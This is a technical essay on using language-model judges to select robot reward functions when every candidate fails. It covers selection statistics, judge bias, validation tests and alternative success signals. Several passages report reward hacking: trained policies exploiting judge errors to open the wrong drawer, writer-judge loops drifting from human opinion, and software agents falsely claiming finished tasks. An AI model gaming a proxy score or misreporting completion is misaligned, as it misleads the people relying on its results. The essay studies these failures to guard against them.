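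Adding more candidates barely helps. Even with 1,000, the gain at σ = 0.2 would be only about 0.13. Averaging four independent judgments of each of the 16 candidates would give the same gain, because it halves the error. Asking the same model four times won't halve the error if it makes the same mistake each time. Writing more varied reward functions may be better, since it increases σ. The Gran Turismo candidates differed mainly in their weights, which may be one reason only 3 of 10 full searches beat the expert-tuned agent.

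Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows a similar drop in accuracy with written answers. GPT-5 scored four ordinary answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. But much of that correlation came from agreement about which prompts got good answers overall, which doesn't help choose between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and picking the answer with the top score achieved 21% of the possible gain.

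Landesberg also included a deliberately bad answer to each prompt. With that answer in the comparison, the judge ordered 88% of pairs correctly instead of 68%, and it achieved 67% of the possible gain instead of 21%, even though it was no better at choosing between the ordinary answers. Tests that mix successful and failed rollouts inflate a judge's results in the same way.

Results for five judges on 500 of the prompts fit the formula's prediction that r is the share of the possible gain:

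| Judge | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 19% |

In a pilot with 24 prompts, all four answers to each prompt came from the same model with the same instructions, which is closer to a round of candidate rewards. The judge's overall correlation was 0.70, but it picked the best answer only 27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The pilot is small, but it suggests that a judge with a good overall correlation may still be poor at picking the best of several similar candidates.

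Ties are part of the problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so two answers to the same prompt tied two-thirds of the time. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% of pairs, and it captured 61% of the possible gain, up from 21%. But in a stricter test that used four answers instead of two and counted the cost of every comparison, comparing pairs did worse than scoring. So pairwise comparison makes sense for failed attempts that would otherwise tie, but it doesn't always help.

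### When a random pick is better

If r is negative, choosing the top score is worse on average than picking at random, and training more candidates gives the designer an even worse starting point. At r = −0.3, the winner is on average 0.35σ less promising than a random pick when there are 5 candidates, and 0.53σ less when there are 16.

A judge can be good overall and still have a negative r among failures. Suppose it scores every successful arm above every failed one but prefers arms that hover neatly beside the cube to arms that swipe at it. If the winner will get more training and the swiping arms are closer to lifting the cube, the judge ranks the failures backwards. None of the studies described so far measured the correlation between a judge's scores for failed candidates and their later success, so even its sign is unknown. Someone who doubts that r is positive should pick at random,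 or at least let the judge choose among only a few candidates.

Even if r isn't negative, selection can also do harm when the winner replaces a reward function from an earlier round. Suppose every new candidate is worse than the stored one by one standard deviation of the judge's error. If the errors are independent, a single candidate will look better than the stored one 16% of the time, at least one of 4 will 50% of the time, and at least one of 16 will 94% of the time. The search records every such replacement as an improvement. Hu and Tang prove that when all the candidates are equally harmful, the chance of a bad replacement rises with the number of candidates.

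One safeguard is to confirm each winner on a second set of tests before accepting it. Hu and Tang chose a winner on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. Over whole runs, this did no better than accepting whatever scored higher, partly because each decision relied on fewer questions. In a reward search, extra test rollouts take little compute compared with training, so a confirmation step needn't reduce the evidence for the first choice. But confirmation catches only errors that change from one set of rollouts to the next.

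### Errors that carry over between rounds

Errors can build up over several rounds when the judge favors something the reward produces, such as smooth movement. The language model starts the next round from the winning reward, so the new candidates will probably move smoothly too. If a candidate wins only because the judge happened to see a lucky episode, that luck doesn't pass to the next round's candidates.

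For example, suppose the judge's score is the sum of a candidate's promise and its polish, which are unrelated. Polish has a standard deviation of 1, promise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and each round has 16 candidates. On average, the winner is 1.73 above the mean in polish but only 0.07 above it in promise. If new candidates start from the winner's levels and vary as much as before, five rounds add about 8.7 to polish and 0.35 to promise. The score rises every round, but almost none of the increase is progress on the task. Real candidates won't inherit everything from the winner, so this example exaggerates how quickly they drift toward polish.

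Hu and Tang measured a milder version of this in language models that rewrote their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, keeping a new version if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. The final score exceeded the model's accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Some of these runs still made large real improvements, so an inflated score doesn't prove that a search has failed. But when a newer model started from instructions that were already good, scores in the 16-question runs rose by an average of 12.5 points on a question-sorting task while accuracy on new questions fell by 2.2. The errors in these experiments came from using too few questions, so adding questions reduced them, but watching more rollouts doesn't reduce a judge's preference for smooth movement.

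The judge's written comments can speed up the drift. In systems such as RDA, the language model writes new rewards to fix whatever the judge criticised. If the judge criticises jerky movement in an arm that was about to lift the cube, the next rewards will penalise jerky movement, and the judge will probably rate the results highly.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that shows how a writer and a judge can move away from human opinion together. It started with 23 college application essays written by people. A language model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, then the same model, with different instructions, rewrote the essay. This continued for five rounds, once with GPT-3.5 in both roles and once with GPT-4. Three people then graded each version with the same marking guide, and nobody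 graded two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the people scored the original essays similarly. The judge's scores then rose well above the people's scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the marking guide where both scores kept rising. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the people's scores were rising by the end.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 grade each essay without the earlier conversation. Those scores stayed close to the human scores, so a general bias toward machine-written text doesn't explain the gap. They then varied how many previous rounds the writer and the judge were given. The gap was clear when both had the same history, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one had more history than the other, the gap was not statistically significant.

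These models are now very old, and newer ones may behave differently. The result still supports the easy precaution of having a judge with no access to earlier comments or scores choose the winner. Another judge can read the history and write the diagnosis.

Later work found similar drift when automatic measurements replaced the judge. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports on agents that repeatedly revised code to improve a performance measure that was easy to compute. On KernelBench, where the task is to speed up code for graphics processors, the measure improved but performance on the real task didn't in 73.8% of runs. The same happened in 46.8% of runs on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says that if the judge also learns during the process, the judge and the system it scores may come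 to share blind spots instead of correcting them. In most reward searches the judge stays fixed, so only the candidates adapt.

### Training a policy on the judge's score

A judge's errors matter more when its score serves directly as the reward, as in the SOLE-R1 experiments, because the learning algorithm then searches for behaviour that the judge scores highly.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations. It opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and only the wrong one in 14.1%. The team then trained it for 5,040 episodes on scores from Robometer or RoboReward-8B, two of the specialised robot judges from the earlier tests. As a control, they trained the same policy on the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The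 table gives the changes in percentage points over 512 test attempts per policy, averaged over three to five training runs:

| Source of the reward | Opened the right drawer | Opened only the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

After training on Robometer, the robot opened the wrong drawer nearly twice as often, yet both judges would have seemed to work if only the success rate had been checked. Robometer's average estimate of success rose from 0.32 to 0.46, while the true rate rose from 17% to 27%. The estimate was about 15 points too high before training and 18 points too high afterwards, too small a change to reveal the increase in wrong-drawer errors. On a real robot arm, the wrong-drawer rate was also higher for policies trained on Robometer, at 24%, than for those trained on the simulator's measure,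 at 10%.

A test of Robometer before training would also have looked good, because most of the failures were easy to recognise: the robot hadn't opened any drawer. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the robot had opened the wrong drawer, which is close to guessing.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises a policy for moving too far from where it started. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the original probability of each attempt by a factor proportional to e^(score/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. An outcome therefore becomes more common at first if its average score is above the average of the attempts it can replace. On the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, attempts that opened the wrong drawer 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so both kinds of drawer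 opening became more common at the expense of ordinary failures, even though successes scored highest on average.

To fix the problem, the team put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original position after each attempt, then rendered the images again for Robometer to score. Wrong-drawer attempts then scored 0.19 on average, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts, while successes averaged 0.61. The success rate rose by 14.1 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's measure.

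A policy that opens the wrong drawer isn't necessarily a bad choice in an all-zero round, because it may need only a corrected target, like the robot that used the wrong basket. Choosing it does harm in this experiment because training on the score repeats the mistake, whereas a reward search can still revise the code that caused it.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contrast for models that solve written problems. Judges that score each step of an answer are often better at picking the best answer than judges that score only the whole answer. But a model trained on the step scores may exploit their errors severely. A judge that is good enough for choosing answers may therefore be unsafe to train on.

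### How much protection a small choice gives

Choosing between a few finished policies exploits a judge's errors much less than training a policy on the judge's scores, because choosing can't create behaviour that none of the candidates has. Any kind of candidate is also at most K times as common among best-of-K winners as among random picks. If one candidate in a hundred fools the judge completely, a set of 16 will include at least one of them only about 15% of the time. A learning algorithm that finds the same trick can repeat it until nearly every episode contains it.

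KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, shows the size of the difference. Picking the best of K moves the distribution of candidates by ln K − (K − 1)/K, which is 0.8 for 5 candidates and 1.8 for 16. The policies that Luo and colleagues trained on Robometer moved by about 2.5 per decision, or roughly 185 over the 75 decisions in an episode. The visible behaviour may have changed less, because the team measured the internal steps that produce each action. The policies trained on the simulator's measure moved almost as far without the same harm, so a large movement is dangerous only if the score is inaccurate for the resulting behaviour.

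But having few options doesn't guarantee safety. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues left the drawer policy unchanged and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed sequences of random noise for the policy to start from. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, but over 64 test attempts, successes fell from 12 to 4 and wrong-drawer attempts rose from 8 to 54. The selector could try each option many times, which averaged out the random errors in the scores, so the judge's bias determined the choice. The best-scoring options were already bad, and the selector only had to pick them. A reward search would have the same problem if the judge's bias happened to favor one of its 16 candidates.

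The protection also weakens with each round. Choosing one candidate from 16 can make a trait at most 16 times as common, but if every new candidate inherits the winner's traits, five rounds can make it up to 16⁵ (about a million) times as common, enough for even a rare trick to spread to most candidates.

Choosing between only a few candidates limits how much selection can magnify a judge's errors, but this protection can disappear entirely if the judge's preferences end up in the reward code. Suppose the judge writes that the gripper should stay close to the cube and move calmly, and the language model adds a reward component for each. The next policies then train for thousands of episodes on those components, so the learning algorithm optimises the judge's preferences directly. An arm that hovers calmly beside the cube will satisfy both components without lifting it.

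## Checking the judge and recovering a real success signal

A designer can test whether a judge favours hovering arms before using it to choose a reward function. On many tasks, every candidate fails early in training and some succeed later. The designer can show the judge only the early failures from these tasks, then check how well its ranking predicts which candidates later succeeded. This is the judge's predictive validity.

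### A test with the outcomes hidden

For each task, the test goes as follows.

1. Train eight candidate rewards and save rollouts from a point where all eight policies still score zero.
2. Find out what each candidate leads to. If the winner of a real round would get more training, finish training all eight and record their success rates. If the language model would revise the winner, have it write the same number of revisions of every candidate, train a policy on each, and record how many succeed.
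3. Show the judge the early rollouts, with the same instructions as in a real search, and have it rank the candidates.
4. Rank them again by a simple distance score, such as how close the gripper came to the cube.
5. Compare both rankings with the outcomes.

The distance score is a useful baseline because it takes almost no effort to compute. If the judge predicts no better than the distance score, there is little reason to use the judge.

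Suppose one task gives these results, where rank 1 is the most promising:

| Candidate | Success after full training | Judge's rank | Distance rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 48% | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 30% | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 22% | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 12% | 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 6% | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 3% | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0% | 6 | 6 |

Eight candidates make 28 pairs. The judge orders 21 correctly and 7 wrongly, so Kendall's τ is (21 − 7) / 28 = 0.50. The distance score orders 18 correctly and 10 wrongly, which gives 0.29.

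The search keeps only the winner, so each method's first choice matters more than the rest of its ranking. The judge's first choice reaches 48% success, compared with an average of 24% for a random pick. Candidate 7, perhaps an arm that hovers beside the cube, ranks first by distance score and reaches 3% success.

Kendall's τ does not capture this because it counts every pair equally. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which compares predicted with real rankings of robot policies, also reports the mean maximum rank violation. This metric takes the largest gap in success among each candidate's wrongly ordered pairs, then averages those gaps across candidates. Lower is better, and in the example it is 19 percentage points for the judge and 32 for distance.

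### How many tasks the test needs

A good result on one task is weak evidence that a judge is useful. With eight candidates, a random ranking reaches a τ of 0.50 or more about 5% of the time. If someone tries five useless judges on one task, there is about a 24% chance that at least one of them does this well.

The number of tasks matters more than the number of candidates or clips, because a judge that misunderstands a task may misjudge all of that task's candidates in the same way. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares 30 versions of automatic judges with human verdicts on phone-operating agents. To account for shared errors, it resamples whole groups of related tasks when calculating confidence intervals.

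For random rankings of eight candidates, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.29. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average of τ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks must be at least about

m = 7.8 × (0.29 / τ)²

That comes to 8 tasks if the true average is 0.3, 17 if it is 0.2, and 66 if it is 0.1. Real judges do better on some tasks than on others, which raises these numbers. Showing that the judge beats the distance score by 0.2 takes about 33 tasks if the errors in the two rankings are unrelated. Three or four tasks may be enough to detect a judge that ranks failures backwards, but are too few to show that a judge is good.

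With 17 tasks, the test needs 136 full training runs, or 544 if each candidate gets four revisions. That is a lot of training, but *ORSO* (2024) reports a check of similar size. The paper describes a method for choosing between rewards while their policies are still training. To check the choices, it trained policies on all 96 candidate rewards for one simulated robot, with five random seeds each, or 480 runs. The chosen rewards included the best of the 96, with an average score of 10.24, and others that scored 9.77 and 9.55. A group that kept early checkpoints and final scores from its past searches already has much of the data for the version of the test with more training.

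### Changing one thing at a time

After the first test, the outcomes are on file, so repeating it costs only the judge's time. Four repeats are worthwhile:

- Reverse the order of the attempts. If the judge's first choice changes, it is responding partly to position.
- Film the same rollouts from another camera. If predictive validity drops, the judge needs the original view, and the real search has to supply it.
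- Hide the reward logs and code. If the ranking becomes useless, the judge was relying on each candidate's own numbers. If it improves, those numbers were misleading the judge.
- Use a judge from another model family. If both models overrate the same candidates, a vote between them won't remove the error.

The designer can reasonably use the judge if its average τ is clearly above zero, it beats the distance score, and none of these changes ruins the result. Otherwise, the designer should choose at random or by whichever simple measure did better.

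An agreement rate from someone else's benchmark can't replace this test. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers, the paper's term for anything that scores robot behaviour. It lists three things that a single agreement rate leaves out: whether the judge or the human was wrong when they disagreed, how wide the confidence interval is, and what kind of rollouts the judge saw. In one of its examples, the same verifier's accuracy on the same tasks differed by eight percentage points between recorded video and video from a model that simulates the robot.

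No published test of this kind seems to cover candidate rewards that all scored zero, although one may exist under another name. Wan and colleagues note that, even in general, researchers rarely measure how much using a judge improves the resulting policy, because each measurement requires a training run.

The closest evidence comes from written answers. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) had language models rank sets of answers and measured how often a correct answer ranked above a wrong one. The judges did much worse on questions that the answering model seldom got right, and worse than chance on the hardest group. The pattern remained when every set had the same ratio of correct to wrong answers, and it also appeared with a second judge model. This suggests that the difficulty of the question matters, as well as the number of failures the judge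 sees.

If the same is true of robots, the test will make the judge look better than it is, because the test can use only tasks that some candidate eventually solves, and a real search may get stuck on a harder one. The designer should therefore include tasks where success came late and from only one or two candidates.

### Ways to do without the judge

It is often better to work on getting F above zero for at least one candidate. Each way of doing this has a drawback, and most introduce a new proxy.

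| Method | Extra cost | What it may favour in place of success |
|---|---|---|
| More test episodes | Little in simulation | Nothing new, since F is unchanged |
| Longer training | As much as another round, if every run doubles in length | Rewards that produce a first success quickly |
| Easier starting states | Extra training, and a simulator that can create the states | Skill at the end of the task only |
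| Checkable milestones | Someone has to write and test the code | Reaching a milestone and stopping there |
| An easier task first | Another reward search and training run | Habits that suit only the easier task |

The designer should first run more test episodes, because they take little compute and don't introduce a proxy. Longer training also keeps F as the measure, and the designer can limit the extra compute by extending only some of the runs. Extending 4 of 16 runs takes a quarter of the compute needed to extend them all.

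The designer could make the task easier by starting some episodes with the cube already in the gripper. The policy only has to lift and hold it, and F may differ between candidates. A second set of episodes could start with the open gripper around the cube, and a third with the gripper above it. The farthest of these starting points from which a policy still succeeds is a graded measure that needs no judge. But a policy that never gripped the cube in training won't have learned to lift it, so the candidates have to train from these states too. A reward with no component for reaching the cube could also do well when the cube starts in the gripper and fail when the gripper starts above it.

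A milestone is an event that a program can detect, such as the cube leaving the table. The best milestones are events that must occur in every successful episode, because a candidate can't skip them and still be close to success. A program that checks the cube's height also won't count hovering as lifting. Passing a milestone doesn't guarantee progress towards the next one, though. In RDA's basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it, so "caught the ball" would have been a misleading milestone.

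Eureka's pen-spinning experiment is the best example of starting with an easier task. A policy trained first to move the pen to random poses and then on the full spinning sequence spun the pen for many cycles. A policy trained on spinning from scratch couldn't complete a single cycle. Neither could the first policy when Ma and colleagues tested it before it trained on the full sequence.

Two policies can both score zero on the harder task while one is a far better starting point, and success on the easier task may show which one. The evidence is a single comparison between policies that differed in their training rather than their rewards, so it doesn't show that scores on an easier task can rank candidate rewards. Searching for the easier task's reward also takes 80 training runs at Eureka's usual settings, or 400 with the five repeats that Ma and colleagues use. The new proxy measures accuracy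 at turning the pen, so a hand that turns it slowly and carefully could score well and still never learn to spin it fast.

### Checks that use a known ordering

Another option is to check the reward functions against attempts whose correct order nobody disputes. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a system called CARD, which writes one reward at a time. Before training on a revised reward, CARD checks whether it scores stored successful rollouts higher than failed ones. This resembles the trajectory alignment coefficient, but uses success and failure in place of a judge's preferences.

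CARD scores each rollout by dividing its total discounted reward by the number of steps. Under the strict definition, a reward function is order-preserving if the lowest-scoring success scores higher than the highest-scoring failure. In practice, CARD accepts a reward function if its ordering accuracy is above 0.8. Otherwise, CARD skips the training and tells the language model how the ordering went wrong.

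In one example, a robot had to unlock a door, and the first revision of its reward made no difference. After feedback about the ordering, the language model added a bonus of 10 for completing the task, and the success rate rose greatly. When Sun, Liu and colleagues removed this kind of feedback on three tasks, performance dropped.

The check divides by the number of steps because episodes often end at the first success, so failures are longer and have more time to collect reward. But the learning algorithm maximises the total, which can rank episodes differently from the average. Suppose a successful arm earns 0.5 per step for 20 steps, and a hovering arm earns 0.2 per step for 100. The success has the higher average, so the reward function passes. With a discount factor of 0.99, though, the totals are about 9.1 for the success and 12.7 for hovering, so the agent earns more by never finishing.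 It would be safer to require successes to have the higher discounted total too.

CARD can't apply this check in the first round because it has no stored rollouts yet. If every attempt in that round fails, it still has no successes to compare with the failures. Someone then has to produce a success another way, such as by controlling the arm by hand.

One demonstration is enough for the method that Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, describe. It ranks reward functions without training a policy on any of them. The ranking rests on two assumptions, that an expert's attempt should score at least as high as anything in a set of recorded attempts, and that it should score higher than copies of itself with random noise added. The dominance score of a reward is

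S = ½ × (share of recorded attempts that score no higher than λ + share of noisy copies that score below λ)

Here λ is the demonstration's total reward, raised slightly by a 1% tolerance. If 90% of the recorded attempts and 70% of the noisy copies stay below λ, S is 0.80. When no rollout in a round succeeds, the failed rollouts could serve as the recorded attempts. A reward function that gives the hovering arm a higher total than the demonstration would then have a lower S.

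A reward function can get a high score even if an agent can't learn from it. For example, a sparse reward gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The demonstration gets a reward of 1, so λ is 1.01, and the failures all get 0. The noisy copies get 1, which is also below 1.01, because PROF leaves their last step unchanged to keep the noise from altering the outcome. The sparse reward therefore gets a perfect S of 1, although an agent that never succeeds can't learn anything from it.

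This is less of a problem in PROF's own setting, where policies learn from a fixed set of recordings that often includes good attempts. On nine tasks with simulated running and hopping robots, policies trained on PROF's rewards scored 724.8 in total, compared with 692.4 for policies trained on the benchmark's own rewards. On six maze tasks, the totals were 409.4 and 378.0. These results support the method as a whole but don't show how much the ranking contributed.

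In the same experiments, the dominance score was an imperfect proxy for policy performance. PROF keeps every candidate and returns the one with the highest score, so extra rounds of revision can't lower that score. But the policies' performance peaked after one round on the running tasks and two on the mazes, then declined. Sun, Lyu and colleagues suggest that the language model had run out of useful information and that reward hacking may have played a part.

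### Recognising the first success

In simulation, a program usually calculates F, so it will detect the first success. On a real robot there may be no such program, but a vision-language model can do this narrower job of detecting success. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes an open model that takes the task, ten frames of an attempt and the last frame from any extra cameras, and estimates the probability that the attempt succeeded. The model is calibrated, so about 80% of the attempts it rates at 80% should be successes. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures.

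| Test attempts | Balanced accuracy | Chance that a success scores above a failure | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268 on a type of robot used in training | 95.2% | 99.3% | 0.032 |
| 459 from unfamiliar labs and robots | 78.2% | 89.0% | 0.148 |

The model is much less reliable in unfamiliar settings. The original model, before Chen trained it on robot videos, did about as well there (90.0% in the third column). A designer with a new robot should therefore label some attempts from their own setting and compare the model's probabilities with those labels.

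Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when successes are very rare. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10 of 1,000 episodes, and the detector is equally accurate on successes and failures. At 95.2% accuracy, it flags about 57 episodes as successes, of which 9 or 10 are real. At 78.2%, it flags about 224, of which only about 8 are real. A person can check 57 short videos in under an hour, and should do so before anyone treats the policy as a success.

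The detector doesn't solve the problem of ranking failures either. Chen points out that it outputs the probability of success and doesn't measure progress. RoboJev also isn't a fully independent check on other models, because GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and sometimes Claude Opus 5.5 labeled about a fifth of its training videos.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, help the detector by showing it pictures of the finished task and the starting position. This raised accuracy from 42% to 100% when the task was to close a tap. But the detector still recognised only 20% of successes in pictures where the robot arm was far from where an expert's would be. Their system therefore runs the detector only if some frame of the episode closely resembles a generated video of success, and otherwise scores the episode as zero.

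This sensibly avoids forcing a verdict on attempts that the model can't judge. In an all-zero round, though, most episodes might never reach the model. To help more of them reach it, the system also rewards the agent for resembling the generated video, which again favours attempts that look close to success. An unconventional solution could earn less of this reward and also go unrecognised by the detector.

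### Handing the choice back to F

The judge should stop choosing as soon as any candidate succeeds. The first success may be a fluke or a fault in the simulator, so someone should watch that episode. Every candidate should then be tested on a larger set of fresh episodes. If the candidates still differ on F, F should determine the choice. The judge can still describe what went wrong and break ties between candidates with similar success rates.

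Until then, the search should keep several candidates. Suppose 2 of 16 are good starting points and the judge is no better than chance. Keeping one candidate retains a good one 12.5% of the time, while keeping four retains at least one good one 45% of the time. The next round can still have 16 candidates, with four revisions of each survivor. A bad choice then does less harm, but the best candidate gets fewer revisions if the judge was right.

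One of the four survivors should be chosen at random. If the judge's picks lead to success no more often than the random ones over many searches, the judge isn't helping. This comparison takes little extra work and uses the tasks the designer cares about. It also makes sense to store the code and final policy of every discarded candidate, because a later success may show that an earlier idea was better than it looked.

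The designer should also limit how many rounds the judge can decide. Wan and colleagues consider a judge that is accurate on average good enough for ranking candidates but not for training on its scores, and each round of revision to suit the judge brings the search closer to training on those scores. After two or three rounds without a success, an easier task or starting state is probably a better use of the training budget than another round of judging.

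Wan and colleagues suggest a check that also works here if the search continues. The judge that made the choices scores the first and latest policies, then several judges that played no part in the choices score them too. If the original judge's score rises from 0.40 to 0.80 and the others' average rises from 0.40 to 0.50, the other judges confirm only 0.10 / 0.40 = 25% of the gain. This check can reveal a problem, but even full agreement can't prove success because the judges may share a bias.

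A judge's approval is not enough reason to accept a final reward. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether language models could detect when software agents falsely claimed to have finished a task. On one benchmark, no judge scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving a judge the full specification of the task didn't help. On another benchmark, the judges tended to mistake a long series of actions for a completed task, even when none of the actions had changed anything.

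The final test should use F, new random seeds and policies trained from scratch. Ma and colleagues train five policies on each final reward and average their results, which reduces the effect of one lucky run. If the task has no F, as with the human-like jump, people who took no part in the search should compare the result with a baseline without knowing which is which. If the task has F and every policy still scores zero on it, the search has not yet found a reward that works, even if the judge rates the best failure highly.
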